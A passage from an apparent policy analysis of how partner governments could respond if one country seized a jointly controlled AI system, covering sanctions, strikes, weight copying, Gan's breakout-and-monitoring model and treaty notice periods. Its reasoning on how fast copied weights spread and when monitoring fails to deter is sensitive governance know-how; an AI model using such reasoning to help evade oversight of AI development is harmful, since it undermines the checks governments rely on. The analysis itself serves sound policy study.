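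To cut off the electricity, the partners would have to sabotage or bomb power lines on the holder's territory. They could stop selling the holder new chips, but it would still have the ones it had seized. Gan's model of a country catching up with a paused rival gives an idea of how much such measures might slow the holder. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader lengthens it to 14.9 months. The partners might therefore slow the holder more by keeping their research secret than by withholding chips, at least if the holder still has something to learn from them.

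An advantage of restarting their own development is that the partners can do it at home, but they need machines. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reports that the fastest completed construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a gigawatt-scale site would take 12 months. Partners who had to build from nothing would need 10 days to detect the seizure, 60 to decide and, even if they matched the four-month record, about 120 to build. They would finish on day 190, 10 days too late.

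The partners also need readable weights, so destroying key shares to stop the holder would hinder them too. They would have to start again from an older model unless they had kept a copy under a separate key in which the holder had no share. It would be much better to settle the backup arrangements before a seizure than during one.

The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues puts sanctions before other responses, except in emergencies. These sanctions include trade and asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Chin and Lincy doubted that new sanctions on Iran could work within a year, and the partners have at most 180 days. Scher and colleagues concede in their commentary that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. Sanctions may still help deter a seizure if the holder expects them to follow and to last.

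The remaining option is force, which the draft would allow as a last resort. Its examples of past practice include the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's centrifuges and the air strikes of June 2025. But a shared AI system is likely to belong to countries on good terms. If the holder were the United States, as MacAskill fears in his plan for Forethought, the partners would include Canada and the Netherlands, and it is hard to imagine either bombing a data centre in Virginia. A threat of force would be more believable against a weaker host, or in a project between rivals.

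### Why copied weights are harder to stop than uranium

An air strike on an enrichment plant can destroy centrifuges that took years to make and install, and bury uranium that took years to enrich. The country may rebuild, since its engineers still know how, but it has to do much of the physical work again. It can't keep a duplicate of its enriched uranium as a backup, because each kilogram can be in only one place.

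A model's weights can be in the data centre and elsewhere at the same time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can send it to another city in about 13 minutes. If the partners bomb the data centre on day 100, the holder may have had usable copies elsewhere for 38 days.

The partners also can't tell whether any copies of the weights are still missing. If Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60% and inspectors found 400 kg, they would know to look for another 40.9 kg. Inspectors who found ten copies of the weights wouldn't know whether there was an eleventh. This makes the limits that Scher and colleagues place on force hard to apply. Under those limits, an attack has to end once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped, or once the attacker decides that the threat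 is over. Inspectors could confirm that a building no longer contained working chips, but they would find it very hard to confirm that nobody had kept the weights.

A copy is still useless without chips, so bombing the site may delay the holder. Suppose the strike on day 100 destroys all the seized machines, and the holder has others with a quarter of their capacity. By then it has completed 30 of the 110 days of the final stage. If a quarter of the compute halves its pace, as in Gan's model, the remaining 80 days of work take 160. The holder then reaches a decisive advantage on day 260 instead of day 180. A strike might delay a small country with no other large data centre by years. It might delay the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI compute, only for as long as it takes to move the work to another site.

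A copied model becomes outdated, which gives the partners one advantage over governments trying to contain uranium. If they can keep developing their own system while limiting the holder's computing power, the stolen copy may matter little in a few years. But they would have to sustain a long technological competition, which they may have set up the shared system to avoid.

Copies don't matter much while the weights are encrypted, because the holder can't read them. The partners' most effective responses are therefore those they can finish by day 62. A longer-lasting lock would push that date later, but the extra time would help only if the partners had a response ready to carry out before the new date.

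### Gan's model of a secret advance

In Gan's model, a follower six months behind the leader secretly breaks a two-power pause. The model also shows when the time to respond becomes too short for the agreement to survive.

The follower makes progress through its own research and by learning from what the leader has already done. The second source shrinks as the gap closes, because less is left to learn, so the follower slows down. In a simple version of the model, where the speed of its own research stays constant, its catch-up time is

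lead in months × (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

Here u is the progress the follower gets from the leader divided by the progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower gets 80% of its progress from the leader, u is 4 and the multiplier is about 2, so a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. The full model, in which research speeds up as compute and capability grow, also gives 12 months, because Gan fitted it to that figure.

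The leader's detection delay plus its implementation delay (the time it needs to restart) must be shorter than the follower's catch-up time, as in the condition D + L < B. If the time left in the pause is shorter than that sum, it replaces the sum in the comparison, because the leader will restart on schedule whether or not it has noticed anything.

Catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding compute. In Gan's example, inspectors take ten months to discover a breach. They would be in time if the breach began at the start of the pause, but if it began in month 12, they would discover it more than a month after the follower had overtaken the leader. A fixed detection deadline can therefore be short enough when governments sign an agreement but too long a year later.

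### How much monitoring deters a breach

Whether a country gains by cheating depends on whether monitoring catches it in time. In Gan's main example, each country values a pause that both keep at 2.5, its own unanswered breakout at 3.2, and an open race at 1.0. A country that waits while the other breaks out gets 0.6. If monitoring catches a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0, as in an open race.

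Let m be the average number of findings a month that monitoring would produce against a cheater. Let w be the response window in months, which is catch-up time minus implementation delay. The chance of catching the cheater in time is then 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln((breakout − race) / (pause − race))

The term ξ measures the temptation to break out, which rises as an unanswered breakout becomes more valuable relative to keeping the pause. With the values above, ξ = ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. With a 12-month window, m has to be at least 0.0319 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

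That seems very little, but it gives the 32% chance of timely detection that, as stated earlier, is enough to deter. The gamble is then worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as keeping the pause. The calculation assumes that a government knows the odds and weighs them coolly.

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the agreement is worth, which limits m to 0.0556 in the example. As the window shrinks, the monitoring needed for deterrence rises towards that limit.

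| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed to deter | Worth paying for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.0319 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.0667 | No |

The two meet in month 18.9, when the window is 6.89 months. After that, cooperation is no longer in both countries' interest. The table assumes that the leader can restart immediately. If restarting takes one month, the limit falls to month 14.8, and if it takes two, to month 10.9. Each month of delay therefore shortens the agreement by about four months.

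The 18.9-month figure is not a forecast, because it depends on national values and monitoring costs that Gan calls illustrative. Gan also says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. Cooperation would last until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, and would never begin if it cost twice as much. The model also leaves out false alarms, which would worry any real government deciding whether to restart a race.

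### Equal rivals

In Gan's model, an agreement is harder to keep when the countries are more similar. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. That is more monitoring than either country would pay for in the main example, but halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible again.

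If the two countries are also equal in capability, a cheater is ahead as soon as it starts, so monitoring cannot deter it if any lead is decisive. The agreement can work only if the cheater needs a substantial lead. If a six-month lead is decisive, cooperation is never in both countries' interest. If the cheater needs nine months, cooperation lasts until month 5.7, and if it needs 12, until month 12.4.

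This version is the closest to a shared AI system, because the holder and the partners have been using the same model. The holder starts level with the partners, whose safety depends on how far ahead it has to get to act decisively.

### What carries over to a seizure

The response condition and the warning about growing compute both apply to a shared system. Partners who settle on a 90-day response and never revise it may find in two years that the holder has added enough chips to break out within those 90 days.

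The deterrence formula needs more care here because Gan's cheater is hidden, and the main difficulty is catching it. A government that sends troops into a data centre is much easier to notice. If temptation were the same as in Gan's example, partners who had to detect a seizure by day 90 would need about 0.13 findings a month, or about 0.44 if AI help brought that date forward to day 26. Detection in 10 days on average corresponds to three findings a month, far above either rate. In the fastest case, no rate of findings is enough, because the partners can't complete their response in time even if they detect the seizure at once. These partners need to put less effort into watching the site and more into deciding and acting faster. The formula fits secret preparation better, since that can continue for years without anyone finding it.

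Another difference is that Gan's response always works to some extent. Once the leader restarts, each country has a fair chance in the race that follows. Partners may not have that chance if they have lost their machines or are still bound by controls that the holder has escaped.

The partners also have to be willing to race. In Gan's main example, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat to restart is believable. Gan also runs the model with the much higher risks of the scenario it is based on, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. The leader would then rather let the other country win than join in, and no monitoring can deter a cheater who knows this. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research during the pause, and the agreement holds only until month 10.4. The partners could easily be in this position, because governments that had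 placed a system under joint control because they thought it dangerous might hesitate to race against a holder that had just removed the controls.

### Notice before leaving

A holder might also leave openly. Treaties usually require notice, which gives the partners warning before the holder acts. Two recent proposals differ greatly on how long the notice period should be.

Scher and colleagues would require a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. They compare this with 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention and one year in the Outer Space Treaty. In that time, the departing country would have to move its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment out of its territory, or make them permanently unusable, while other members watched. It could still face sanctions or attack after leaving if it tried to build superintelligence.

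Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving an agreement that limits the computing power used to train AI. He considers a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. If it can finish in four months, it could overtake a member that must wait 12 months to leave. About 70% of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites require more than four months' notice. He says his estimate assumes that construction times won't change and that members can't reliably predict or prevent a build-up outside the agreement.

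The two figures differ because a long notice period protects the members who stay, while a short one protects a member who has to leave because an outsider is catching up. The partners in a shared AI system are mostly worried about the holder, so they have good reason to prefer the longer period. In the example, four months' notice would be enough if the holder respected it. The partners need 90 days to decide and act, so they would finish about 30 days before the holder was free to take the site. With 12 months, they might also have time to build a replacement data centre.

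In a withdrawal clause, what happens to the machines matters more than the length of the notice period. If the holder could give notice, wait and then keep everything on its soil, the clause would give it a lawful way to break out. The partners should require it to surrender or disable the shared machines before it leaves, and they should keep permission to run them until it has. A holder that wants the system would then gain nothing by giving notice, and would probably seize the site without warning. But its partners would at least not have to spend part of their 60 days arguing about whether the seizure was lawful.
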